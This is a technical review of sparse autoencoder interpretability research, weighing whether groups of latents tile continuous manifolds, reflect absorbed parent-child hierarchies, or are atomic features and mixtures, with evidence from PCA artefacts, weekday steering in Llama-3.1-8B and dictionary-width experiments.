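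Projection can reveal an absorbed parent for the same reason, because it keeps the parent's direction even where the parent latent doesn't fire. A mismatch between the second and fourth views therefore shows that the SAE's latent activations leave something out, which could be a parent or the continuous stretch between two tiles.

The comparison covers two concepts and is based on how the plots look. Projection also includes anything else the network represents along those directions, so it works best with prompts in which little changes except the variable. But a researcher who has found an unlabelled group doesn't know what that variable is.

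### Why ordered data draw arcs

PCA can make almost any ordered data look curved. Suppose, for example, that the activation vectors for two ages are similar when the ages are close and unrelated when they are far apart. The first principal component usually contrasts low ages with high ones, and the second contrasts the middle with both ends. If $t$ runs from 0 to 1 along the order, the scores on these two components are roughly $\cos \pi t$ and $\cos 2\pi t$. Since $\cos 2u = 2\cos^2 u - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola.

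A random walk in a space with very many dimensions traces a clean arc when plotted on its first two principal components, even though each step goes off in a new direction and the path has no simple shape. The first component holds about 61% of the variance and the second another 15%. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that the principal components of Brownian motion are waves of increasing frequency, so turning points in such plots need independent evidence.

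The first six components explain about 91% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar figure for character counts, which would therefore be weak evidence of a manifold without their interventions.

A cyclic order produces a ring instead of an arc. For example, a seven-step random walk that returns to its start forms a heptagon in its first two components, which hold about two-thirds of its variance. Separate categories can also produce a ring. The seven absorbed children have pairwise cosines of 0.5, and raising the cosine between neighbouring days to 0.55 makes the plot show a perfect heptagon in calendar order. However, these two components hold only 39% of the variance, and the directions still span seven dimensions.

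Neuroscientists call a version of this problem phantom oscillations, which Shinn described in 2023. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), noise, smoothness across time or space, or small shifts between observations can produce them. Each principal component typically has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. In a comment on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that PCA optimises for particular statistics of the data, which may not match the most intuitive reading of the plot.

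Shuffling the labels is too weak a control. Seven days can be ordered around a ring in 360 ways, ignoring direction and starting point, so the calendar order is unlikely to be an accident, but any process that makes neighbouring days similar would produce it. A stricter comparison would generate artificial vectors with the same similarity between neighbours but no shared plane, and put them through the same steps, including any choice of clusters and planes by eye. The real group should concentrate much more of its variance in two dimensions than the artificial groups. *From Neurons to Neutrons* makes a looser comparison of this kind for a network trained on nuclear physics, arguing that noise alone wouldn't produce patterns such as a split between even and odd proton numbers.

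Passing the stricter test would show that the group has a real low-dimensional shape. Seven categories on a heptagon would pass it too.

### Do the days fill the circle?

If the days of the week are samples of a continuous circle, some inputs should produce activations between them. Engels and colleagues note that the days in their plots sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. But they also found a "weekend" representation between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral 7B, and "winter" between December and January. Both findings fit a circle, but they also fit a hierarchy, because a parent feature representing what Saturday and Sunday share could easily lie between them.

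Their better evidence comes from phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the early phrases shift the activation towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. This is close to the continuity test Olah suggested.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times for each day. The shifts were in the expected direction but were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Nearly all the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the days.

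They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the part of the early-to-late direction that lies outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but it doesn't seem to use the position between two days to predict the hour.

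Another possibility is that the gaps represent uncertainty between days. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how likely each day was. As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days. Its radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain. Averages are a poor way to look for intermediate values here, because the average over many sentences could still fall between two days when some activations sat near one day and some near the other.

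In about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a day name, activations seemed to fill the ring. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, mostly because context shifted all seven days together. When the researchers swapped the final day for each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared.

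A cruder test points to the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues, in their study of representation geometry, ran a clustering algorithm on weekday activations from three language models and found six to nine clusters, both before and after the SAE. This is weak support because the algorithm looks for dense clumps, and some of them could reflect the wording of the prompts.

Given these results, the days in Llama-3.1-8B are better described as seven categories arranged in a circle than as a continuum. The ring is still real, because the days follow calendar order and other experiments show that models use the plane. The results don't settle the question for other variables. Temperatures and colours, unlike day names, vary continuously in the world, and Gupta and colleagues leave them for future work.

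### What smooth steering shows

Steering is a more direct test because a researcher can set an activation between two known values and observe the output. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the average positions for values such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's outputs changed smoothly, including when it named colours or described temperatures. They take this as evidence that the manifolds influence the model's behaviour.

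Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages and steered along it in 50 steps. For comparison, they steered in a straight line between the same endpoints.

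Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering along the straight line often made it jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes moved it to unrelated words. To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far each steered path deviated from it.

| Variable | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along the straight line |
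|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, choosing a natural path through the output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path was closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was. For days, the $R^2$ was 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the activations matters for behaviour, and that following it gives better control.

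Orderly transitions under steering are weak evidence of a continuum, because steering along a curve produces them for letters, which have nothing between them, as well as for ages. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the 25 separate points of a five-by-five grid and let the model learn the grid from its prompt. Steering still moved smoothly from one point to the next.

The output probabilities are a continuous function of the activation, so they should change smoothly along the fitted curve. The curve also passes through the averages in the right order because the researchers supplied that order. Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, the model may give each day a probability of one half, but a blend of two categories would produce the same result.

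How quickly the output changes is more informative. If the days are separate states, the output should barely change near each day and then change quickly in between. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern when they steered at layer 2 and read the effect at layer 28. The model was least sensitive to small pushes at the seven days, and these stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at that layer. When Gupta and colleagues used Wurgaft and colleagues' questions but steered at layer 2, the output also changed in steps.

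However, the steps could partly reflect the output vocabulary, which has a separate token for each day. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the day names from the output, the pattern became weaker but didn't disappear. They also caution that researchers don't fully understand why stable regions form, or how reliably these regions mark the activations a model normally produces. Activations between two days may never have occurred in the network, so high sensitivity there could come from the fitted curve leaving the usual range.

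An intermediate output with its own meaning would be stronger evidence for a continuum. The predicted hour was a test for this, and the days did not show it. Wurgaft and colleagues did find such outputs in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car climbing a hill. Steering along the curve for the car's position produced frames with the car at places between the start and the end, while steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump. The car's position is continuous in the training data, so the network had seen the positions in between.

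## What happens to a group when the dictionary is widened or retrained?

All the tests so far examine a single trained SAE. We can also change the SAE, by giving it more latents or training it again. The network is fixed and its features stay the same, so any change in a group of latents comes from the SAE, and the explanations predict different changes.

| Explanation | With a wider dictionary | After a new training run |
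|---|---|---|
| The latents tile a manifold | Tiles become narrower and more numerous, and neighbours point in more similar directions | The borders between tiles move, but the tiles cover the same space |
| A hierarchy with absorption | More children get latents, and the parent latent stops firing on each of them | The parent latent has gaps again wherever children have latents |
| Atomic features, which may include parents and children | Frequent features keep their latents, rarer ones gain them, and lost parents return | Frequent features get the same latents again |
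| Separate features that occur together | Latents that mixed two features come apart | The same mixtures appear on the same text, and others on different text |

Peng and colleagues hold the atomic view.

### Dividing the latents among features

Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a budget problem. An SAE with $N$ latents assigns $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, and its average loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

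where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which the feature occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on those tokens when the feature has $n_i$ latents. The loss splits up this neatly because they assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. They acknowledge that absorption breaks the first assumption and that real features overlap.

An on/off feature needs only one latent, but a manifold can use many more. Michaud and colleagues show this by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. In their SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and each latent fires on a shorter arc as the number of latents grows. Each added latent lowers the loss only slightly, but the loss doesn't level off until there are dozens of latents.

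A slight improvement can be enough to justify another tile if the manifold is common. Suppose the manifold occurs on 5% of tokens and one more tile would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The tile would then reduce the average loss by 0.00005. A latent for an on/off feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 would reduce it by at most 0.00001. Adding the tile therefore lowers the loss more, even if the rare feature is left without a latent.

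To see when this happens on a large scale, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws. The $i$-th most frequent feature occurs at a rate proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so frequencies fall faster if $\alpha$ is large. The loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, so extra tiles keep helping for longer if $\beta$ is small. The best allocation gives each feature a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, which has these consequences:

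| As the width $N$ grows | $\beta > \alpha$ | $\beta < \alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features with a latent | Grows in proportion to $N$ | Grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Number of latents on a common manifold | Grows more slowly than $N$ | Grows in proportion to $N$ |
| Loss | Falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ | Falls as $N^{-\beta}$ |

When $\beta < \alpha$, manifolds take latents from rarer features. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE 32 times as wide finds only about 11 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were on/off features. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million on the manifold.

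### Are real SAEs in this regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real network. They try to estimate $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. When they rank the latents by firing frequency, they find power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their own model the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these exponents would make $\alpha$ negative, and manifolds would not crowd out rarer features. They also make a highly speculative estimate, from the rate at which language models improve with size, that $\alpha$ is between 0.07 and 0.34.

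They estimate $\beta$ by training SAEs on artificial manifolds. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ is about 0.05, and the loss is still falling at 10,000 latents. A $\beta$ that low would cause trouble if $\alpha$ were 0.07 or more.

However, real features also vary in strength. When the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the worry.

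A likely reason is that a ReLU latent has a fixed threshold, so the arc of the circle it fires on changes with the feature's strength, which is the circle's radius. At radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.92 fires on an arc of about 45 degrees. At radius 2 it fires on about 125 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. A TopK SAE doesn't have this problem, because it keeps the best-aligned latents whatever the radius. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their result may not carry over to TopK.

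Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in real SAEs. If many latents tile one manifold, neighbouring tiles should have almost the same decoder direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few latents had such a close neighbour, though some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined further, these neighbours were all dead, meaning they never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters. The SAE may have started to tile a manifold there and then lost some tiles to the sparsity penalty, but this is only a guess.

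In Inception-v1, a vision model, a larger share of latents had very similar neighbours. These could be tiles, but they could also be duplicates of one latent, since an L1 penalty does little to discourage duplication.

This check can detect only very fine tilings. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to 14 degrees, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours are that similar. Seven evenly spaced latents for the days of the week would have a cosine of only 0.62 with their neighbours. Manifolds with more dimensions can hold many more latents without neighbours becoming that similar. In eight dimensions, for example, 10,000 directions can all be more than 20 degrees apart. The Gemma Scope results therefore make very fine tilings of circles unlikely, but an SAE could still use thousands of latents on a manifold with more dimensions.

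### A theory in which lost parents return

Peng and colleagues assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds and work out what SAEs should then learn. Their postulate is that the vector for an input $x$ has the form

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are fixed directions, and $z(x)$ lists the feature strengths, at most $K$ of which are above zero. The directions must differ enough that no two sparse combinations give the same vector.

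They call these features atomic because of a theorem. If the inputs cover enough combinations of features, any other exact description of the same vectors with fewer directions must use at least twice as many of them on some input. They illustrate this informally with a person who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk and invents one word for both. To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so the invented word saves nothing.

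A real SAE has far fewer latents than the network has features, and its reconstruction is only approximate. The recovery principle describes which features it should find anyway. Let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most frequent. An SAE with $m$ latents, the right sparsity and a loss close to the best possible recovers every feature whose frequency satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

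where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$. As the SAE gets wider, $T(m)$ falls and more features meet the condition, while those that already met it continue to do so. Latents for frequent features should therefore appear in every wider SAE.

The guarantee covers only a small part of a dictionary. If feature frequencies fall as $i^{-2}$, the number of guaranteed features grows with the square root of the SAE's width $m$, so doubling that number requires an SAE four times as wide. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recover many more features than the guarantee covers in simulations.

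The principle also requires that, for any two features, each occurs fairly often without the other. If two features always occur together in the text, no SAE can separate them, even with a wider dictionary.

A child feature breaks this requirement because it never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues prove a second version for families with one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. If the family is frequent enough, the SAE recovers which of the three features are present. It may not recover their exact directions, because the re-parameterisation identity allows several equally good choices of direction.

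This version assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary enough relative to each other to cover the whole range of combinations. If the two strengths are always equal, as in the simplest absorption example, the absorbed solution is already perfect and a separate parent latent would not improve it. Widening the dictionary alone therefore may not restore a lost parent latent.

### Molecules

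Peng and colleagues call a latent a "molecule" if its direction mixes several atomic features. They use molecules to explain feature splitting, with "pet" as the parent and "dog" and "cat" as its children.

| Latents available | What they represent | Active on one input | Does a latent fire on every pet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | "Pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" | 1 | Yes |
| Two | "Pet + dog" and "pet + cat" | 1 | No |
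| Three | "Pet", "dog" and "cat" | 2 | Yes |

With only two latents, the SAE loses the general latent, although both remaining latents contain its direction. To recover it, the SAE needs a third latent and must activate two latents on each input. An SAE that allows too few active latents per input could therefore keep the molecules no matter how wide it is.

Molecules would also explain why related latents often point in similar directions. In Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues suggest that all three contain a shared direction for the area. If so, latents for these places should no longer cluster in an SAE with enough latents and enough of them active at once.

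For latents that respond to words beginning with "a" and a particular second letter, the median cosine similarity between latents is 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. Tiles on a manifold should become more similar as the SAE gets wider, so these latents don't behave like tiles. But nobody would expect a manifold here, and the wider SAE also has twice as many active latents. Repeating the measurement with days or colours, while keeping the number of active latents fixed, would be more informative.

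Some molecules combine features with no common parent. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which have separate latents in the 131,072-latent SAE. Separate features that share a word explain this case well, as does the mixing that feature hedging causes in narrow SAEs. A manifold doesn't explain it, because an electrical transformer isn't an intermediate value between a film and a mathematical transform.

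### Nine widths on two embedding models

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. They used two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, and about 90 million texts. Embedding models produce one vector per text, so two latents co-activate here when both are active on the same text. They suggest testing the theory next on activations inside language models.

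Their SAEs also differ in $k$, the number of latents that can be active on one text. $k$ is 32 for SAEs with a width of up to 4,096, 64 for those above that and up to 32,768, and 128 for the two widest.

A latent counts as persistent if every wider SAE has a one-to-one match for it with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The table also shows results for the narrower SAE with a $k$ of 128, as in the two widest.

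| Width | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, $k$ = 128 | Nemotron, $k$ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

About 70% of the directions at a width of 4,096 persist through five wider SAEs, which is strong evidence against the idea that widening replaces most latents with narrower ones. At a width of 32,768, most latents did not persist, even though they had to reappear in only two wider SAEs.

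The results with $k = 128$ do not fit the theory well. In the theory, the right sparsity depends on the network and is the same at every width. If 128 is close to the right value for the largest SAEs, it should also suit the smaller ones, but it reduces persistence in five of the six cases. Peng and colleagues conclude that increasing $k$ with width is reasonable. A 512-latent SAE with $k = 128$ uses up to a quarter of its latents on a single text, so it may be too small for the theory's assumptions to hold.

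Frequent latents are more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a random persistent latent is more frequent than a random non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. This could also happen if SAEs learn rare latents less reliably because they have fewer examples of them.

### The "a" latent that disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues tested whether parents and children appear together in wide SAEs, using three sets of labels: the first one or two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, they picked the single latent and threshold that identified it best in one half of the data, then measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

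This shows that wide SAEs can have good latents for general and specific categories at once, but it doesn't always show that those latents fire together. For cities, the researchers tested continent latents on "what continent is [city] in" and country latents on "what country is [city] in", so the two kinds of latent responded to different texts. Without such a question, no SAE reliably detected the continent.

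The latent for words beginning with "a" shows how a parent latent can be lost and recovered. For each word beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the selected "a" latent fires in the Gemini SAEs.

| Width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

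At a width of 2,048, separate latents cover most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each contains part of the general "a" direction. At 131,072, a general "a" latent reappears alongside the specific ones. The F1 score for "a" therefore falls and then rises as the SAE gets wider, and some other letters show the same pattern.

However, the dip disappears when Peng and colleagues give the smaller SAEs a $k$ of 128. The "a" latent seems to have disappeared because too few latents could be active, and its return could be due to the increase in $k$ as much as the extra width. They suggest that feature splitting may mainly result from too strict a limit on the number of active latents.

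This brings the result close to the absorption account of Chanin and colleagues, in which strong sparsity is also the cause. But absorption should get worse as an SAE gets wider, as it did for most designs in SAEBench, whereas the atomic theory predicts an eventual recovery if enough latents can be active. A useful experiment would keep $k$ at 32 while widening the SAE to 131,072 latents. If the "a" latent still returned, widening alone would be enough to recover it. If it didn't, the atomic theory could still be right, because it predicts recovery only at a suitable sparsity.

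Peng and colleagues also searched the widest Gemini SAE for hierarchies, using no labels and a stricter form of activation coverage, and found 114,762 parent-child pairs. Many of their examples are convincing, such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". But the "Food" hierarchy they selected also includes latents for calorie questions and "Percent Daily Value" notices, which appear in texts about food but aren't kinds of food. Hierarchies found in wide SAEs therefore still have to be tested to rule out mere co-occurrence.

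### Could tiles explain the latents that don't persist?

A manifold could explain why some latents disappear and why others persist. If a cosine of 0.7 counts as a match, two directions can match while slightly more than 45 degrees apart. On a circle centred on the origin, every direction is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced tiles. The borders between tiles could all move and each old tile would still have a match, so persistent directions can't rule out the tiling of a circle.

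Manifolds with more dimensions leave larger gaps. A direction midway between three perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them. If one SAE has a latent there and a wider one has latents only along the axes, the first latent has no match. Latents like this one could be among the roughly 30% of directions that don't persist at a width of 4,096.

Comparing latents' activations is a stricter test than comparing their decoder directions. If a wider SAE divides each tile into four, the on/off correlation between an old tile and any of its replacements is only about 0.5. When Peng and colleagues required an activation correlation of 0.7, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents at a width of 4,096 persisted. Most of these latents therefore aren't tiles that kept dividing as the dictionary grew 32-fold. They could still be tiles of manifolds that stopped gaining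 latents early, as in the experiments where the radius varied. The character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose ranges barely changed with dictionary size, seem to behave this way.

Peng and colleagues also argue that atomic features can explain manifolds, because correlations between their activations can produce a curved shape even if the features' directions are unrelated. They recover such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents. If this explanation is right, latents can form a visible curve and still persist when the dictionary is widened or retrained.

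What replaces a lost latent would help decide between these explanations. A tile should be replaced by narrower latents that each cover part of its range and lie in a few shared dimensions. A molecule such as "pet + dog" should be replaced by two latents that fire together, and one like the "transform" latent by latents that fire on different texts and point in largely unrelated directions. Peng and colleagues break down selected molecules in this way, but they use the latents of the widest SAE as stand-ins for the atomic features. Those latents could also be tiles or molecules that a still wider SAE would divide.

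### New seeds, new texts and new designs

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) argued in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* that changing only the seed changes what an SAE learns. Peng and colleagues repeated this comparison on Gemini embeddings, using the same 0.7 threshold. A second seed reproduced 92% of the directions at a width of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768.

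At a width of 512, 92% of the latents reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed, but only 59% persist in all wider SAEs. At least 33% are therefore reproducible but missing from at least one wider SAE. A narrow dictionary can evidently produce the same mixtures of features with different seeds, so agreement between seeds isn't enough to show that a latent matches one of the network's features.

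In an SAE with 32,768 latents, 46% of the latents have no match after retraining with only a new seed, and 52% don't persist when the SAE is widened. The SAEs of different widths also come from separate training runs, so much of the apparent effect of widening at this size could come from retraining.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute this instability to the many equally good ways to tile a manifold. Their explanation fits best for manifolds with three or more dimensions, because rotated tilings of a circle would still match at a cosine of 0.7. The recovery principle suggests that two runs may instead learn the same frequent features but use their remaining latents for different rare ones. To compare these explanations, one could check whether the unmatched latents are rare, and whether groups of them span the same space in both runs even though the individual directions differ.

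Changing the training text tests the co-occurrence explanation more directly. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections, including one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across pairs of collections, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to none, of the principal components. The matched latents are unlikely to be accidents of one collection, but features that co-occur in nearly all text could still produce them. The unmatched latents are harder to interpret, because a feature may be too rare in one collection to get a latent, and a new seed would also have changed some latents.

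Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs in Llama-3.1-8B using optimal transport, which matches the latents of two dictionaries so that the total difference between them is smallest. It doesn't require knowing in advance which latents correspond. Agreement was weak for decoder directions, slightly better but still unclear for activations on random text, and strong for activations on points from one manifold, such as the days of the week. They conclude that SAEs share the geometry of a manifold but not the individual latents that represent it.

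This fits the tiling view, but strong agreement on a manifold comes partly from good reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. If the inputs differed only in the day, seven separate day categories, or a parent with seven children, would also give similar results in any accurate SAE. The comparison also mixes the effect of a new training run with the effects of design, width and sparsity. Repeating it with several seeds of one design, and including first letters as a variable with no continuum, would show whether the agreement is specific to manifolds.

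## How a wrong reading misleads the grouping of latents

Researchers often group latents without first checking how they are related. They then use each group as a unit when they count how often it fires, steer along its directions or treat it as one step in a model's computation. All of these uses assume something about what the group represents.

### Grouping by mutual information

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use groups of latents to predict what a language model will learn from preference data, where each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. (Bhalla also led the manifold study discussed above.) They group latents because a large SAE can split one behaviour into many narrow latents. Their SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has about 65,000 latents, and the grouping has four steps:

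1. For each sample of the SAE's training text, record which latents fire.
2. For each pair, compute the mutual information between the latents' on/off states and divide it by the geometric mean of their entropies:

$$\widehat{\text{MI}}(A,B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H_A H_B}} \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} p(a,b)\, \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

3. Keep the 1% of pairs with the highest scores as links in a graph.
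4. Split the graph with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, and drop groups with fewer than four latents.

This leaves 814 groups. The cut-off is generous, because 1% of all pairs gives each latent about 650 links on average.

Mutual information rises with any dependence, so in principle it links latents that exclude each other as well as latents that fire together. For rare latents, though, exclusion barely raises it. The table applies the formula to the invented day latents from earlier sections.

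| Pair | Unit of counting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General day latent and "Monday" | Token | 0.27 |
| The same pair, if the general latent goes silent wherever "Monday" fires | Token | 0.0006 |
| "Monday" and "Tuesday" | Token | 0.0003 |
| "Monday" and "Tuesday" | Block of 256 tokens | 0.27 |

If we count co-occurrence by token, seven latents that tile a manifold would probably fall below the threshold for grouping, and so would seven absorbed children, unless some other latent fires with all of them. If we count over longer samples, both sets would pass the threshold, along with any features that share a topic. A score of 0.27 can come from a parent and its child or from two alternatives that appear in the same texts. The score is also symmetric, so we can't use it to tell which latent would be the parent.

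A second analysis in the same study groups latents by the prompts they fire on, using one value per latent for each whole prompt. This analysis could easily group the "timetable" latent with the day latents, since people who ask about timetables mention days.

The researchers checked their predictions by training the model on the preference data. The predicted and observed changes in the groups matched closely ($R^2 = 0.9$), and less closely when the predictions depended on the type of prompt (0.58). They also kept only effects that had the same sign in both halves of the data. These are good tests of the predictions, but they don't show how the latents in a group are related. Both halves come from the same dataset, so a relationship that exists only in that dataset would appear in both. If the individual latents change predictably, so will their average, whatever they have in common. Random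 groups of the same size would be a useful control.

Whether the study's group score is meaningful depends on how the latents in the group are related. For each example, a latent counts +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The group's score is the average of these values. This works if the latents all indicate one thing that is either present or absent. But suppose ten latents tile a scale from casual to formal, and the preferred response is always the more formal one. If three formal latents count +1, three casual ones count −1, and the rest count 0, the score is zero despite the consistent preference for formality.

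### Grouping by caption

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model to group the units of an attribution graph, which shows which internal units contributed to one particular output. Researchers can spend an hour or two grouping the units of a single graph by hand. The units here are latents of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. GPT-5 mini describes each latent from five texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. It then groups the 50 most influential latents by their descriptions, assigns the rest to groups in batches, and finally merges or drops groups.

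Captions can separate features that merely occur together, since "Monday" and "timetable" get different captions however often their latents fire on the same token. They can also group latents that never fire together, such as those for the seven days. But "fires on Tuesday" describes a latent equally well whether it is a tile of a manifold, a child that has absorbed its parent, or a plain category. Activating texts also don't show where a latent fails to fire, so five examples of the general day latent firing can't reveal that it misses "Sunday". An absorbing latent, such as the one for "short", would probably get a caption about that word that doesn't mention the "starts with S" direction it carries.

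The groups also depend on the prompt. For a question about Dallas, the instructions allow GPT-5 mini to keep Texas separate and merge the neighbouring states. That makes the graph easier to read, but it means a group isn't a claim about how the network stores states in general.

Patel and colleagues checked their groups in three ways:

- A language model had to pick a group's latent out of ten descriptions. It succeeded 81% to 83% of the time for groups of roughly the size that people make, compared with 67% for groups made by people and 22% for random ones. The same kind of description goes into making the groups and scoring them, which favours the automatic method.
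- A language model had to pick out the texts that activate a group. Here, the automatic and human groups both scored about 82%, and random groups 55%.
- The researchers asked 100 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found a group for that step in 97 cases. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely.

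The last result is good evidence that the groups affect the model's answer, but it would be the same whether the "Texas" latents were a parent and its children or separate features that the prompt had activated together. The researchers found their labels too coarse for arithmetic, where the internal structure is better known.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) used arithmetic as a test for this reason. They recorded latents on the equals sign of all 100 sums of two digits and plotted each latent's activity on a ten-by-ten grid. A latent for "the first number is 5" fills one row of the grid. A method that identifies this latent only as "arithmetic" can't match it to the right partner. Volunteers who didn't know which method produced each match preferred the researchers' method to the alternatives, including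 one based on captions.

That method compares the activation vectors on which two latents fire most strongly. The distance between the latents is how far one set of vectors must be moved to match the other. When the researchers sorted 50 latents into five groups this way, a language model identified a group's members slightly more often than it did with caption-based groups (60% against 58% in Gemma-2-2B, and 69% against 65% in GPT-2 Small). Guessing would give about 50%, since half of the candidates were members.

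This distance has an advantage where absorption occurs, because the activation vector for "short" still contains the "starts with S" direction when the "S" latent is inactive. But if two unrelated features always occur on the same tokens in the same proportions, the distance between their latents is zero. The method also puts every latent into one of a fixed number of groups. Cao and colleagues prove that a latent's assignment is stable if the sampling error is less than half the gap between its distances to the nearest and second-nearest groups, and they suggest leaving latents with a small gap ungrouped. Leaving them out would be sensible with any method, though a stable group can still have the wrong explanation.

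### False axes and false taxonomies

Suppose an SAE has latents for "hamster", "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", all of which have absorbed the parent "pet". They never fire together, and their decoder directions are similar because they share the parent's direction. A researcher who mistakes them for tiles of a manifold might order them by size, fit a curve through them and steer along it. Halfway between "hamster" and "rabbit", the steered vector contains "pet" at full strength and each animal at half strength. The researcher expects this vector to represent an animal of intermediate size, but it is a blend of two categories.

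The output might not reveal this mistake, since Wurgaft and colleagues got orderly transitions even for letters. Gupta and colleagues documented a false axis for the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, where moving halfway to the next day hardly changed the predicted hour. They didn't show that the day latents had absorbed a parent, so a false axis in an absorbed family is an inference from the mechanism.

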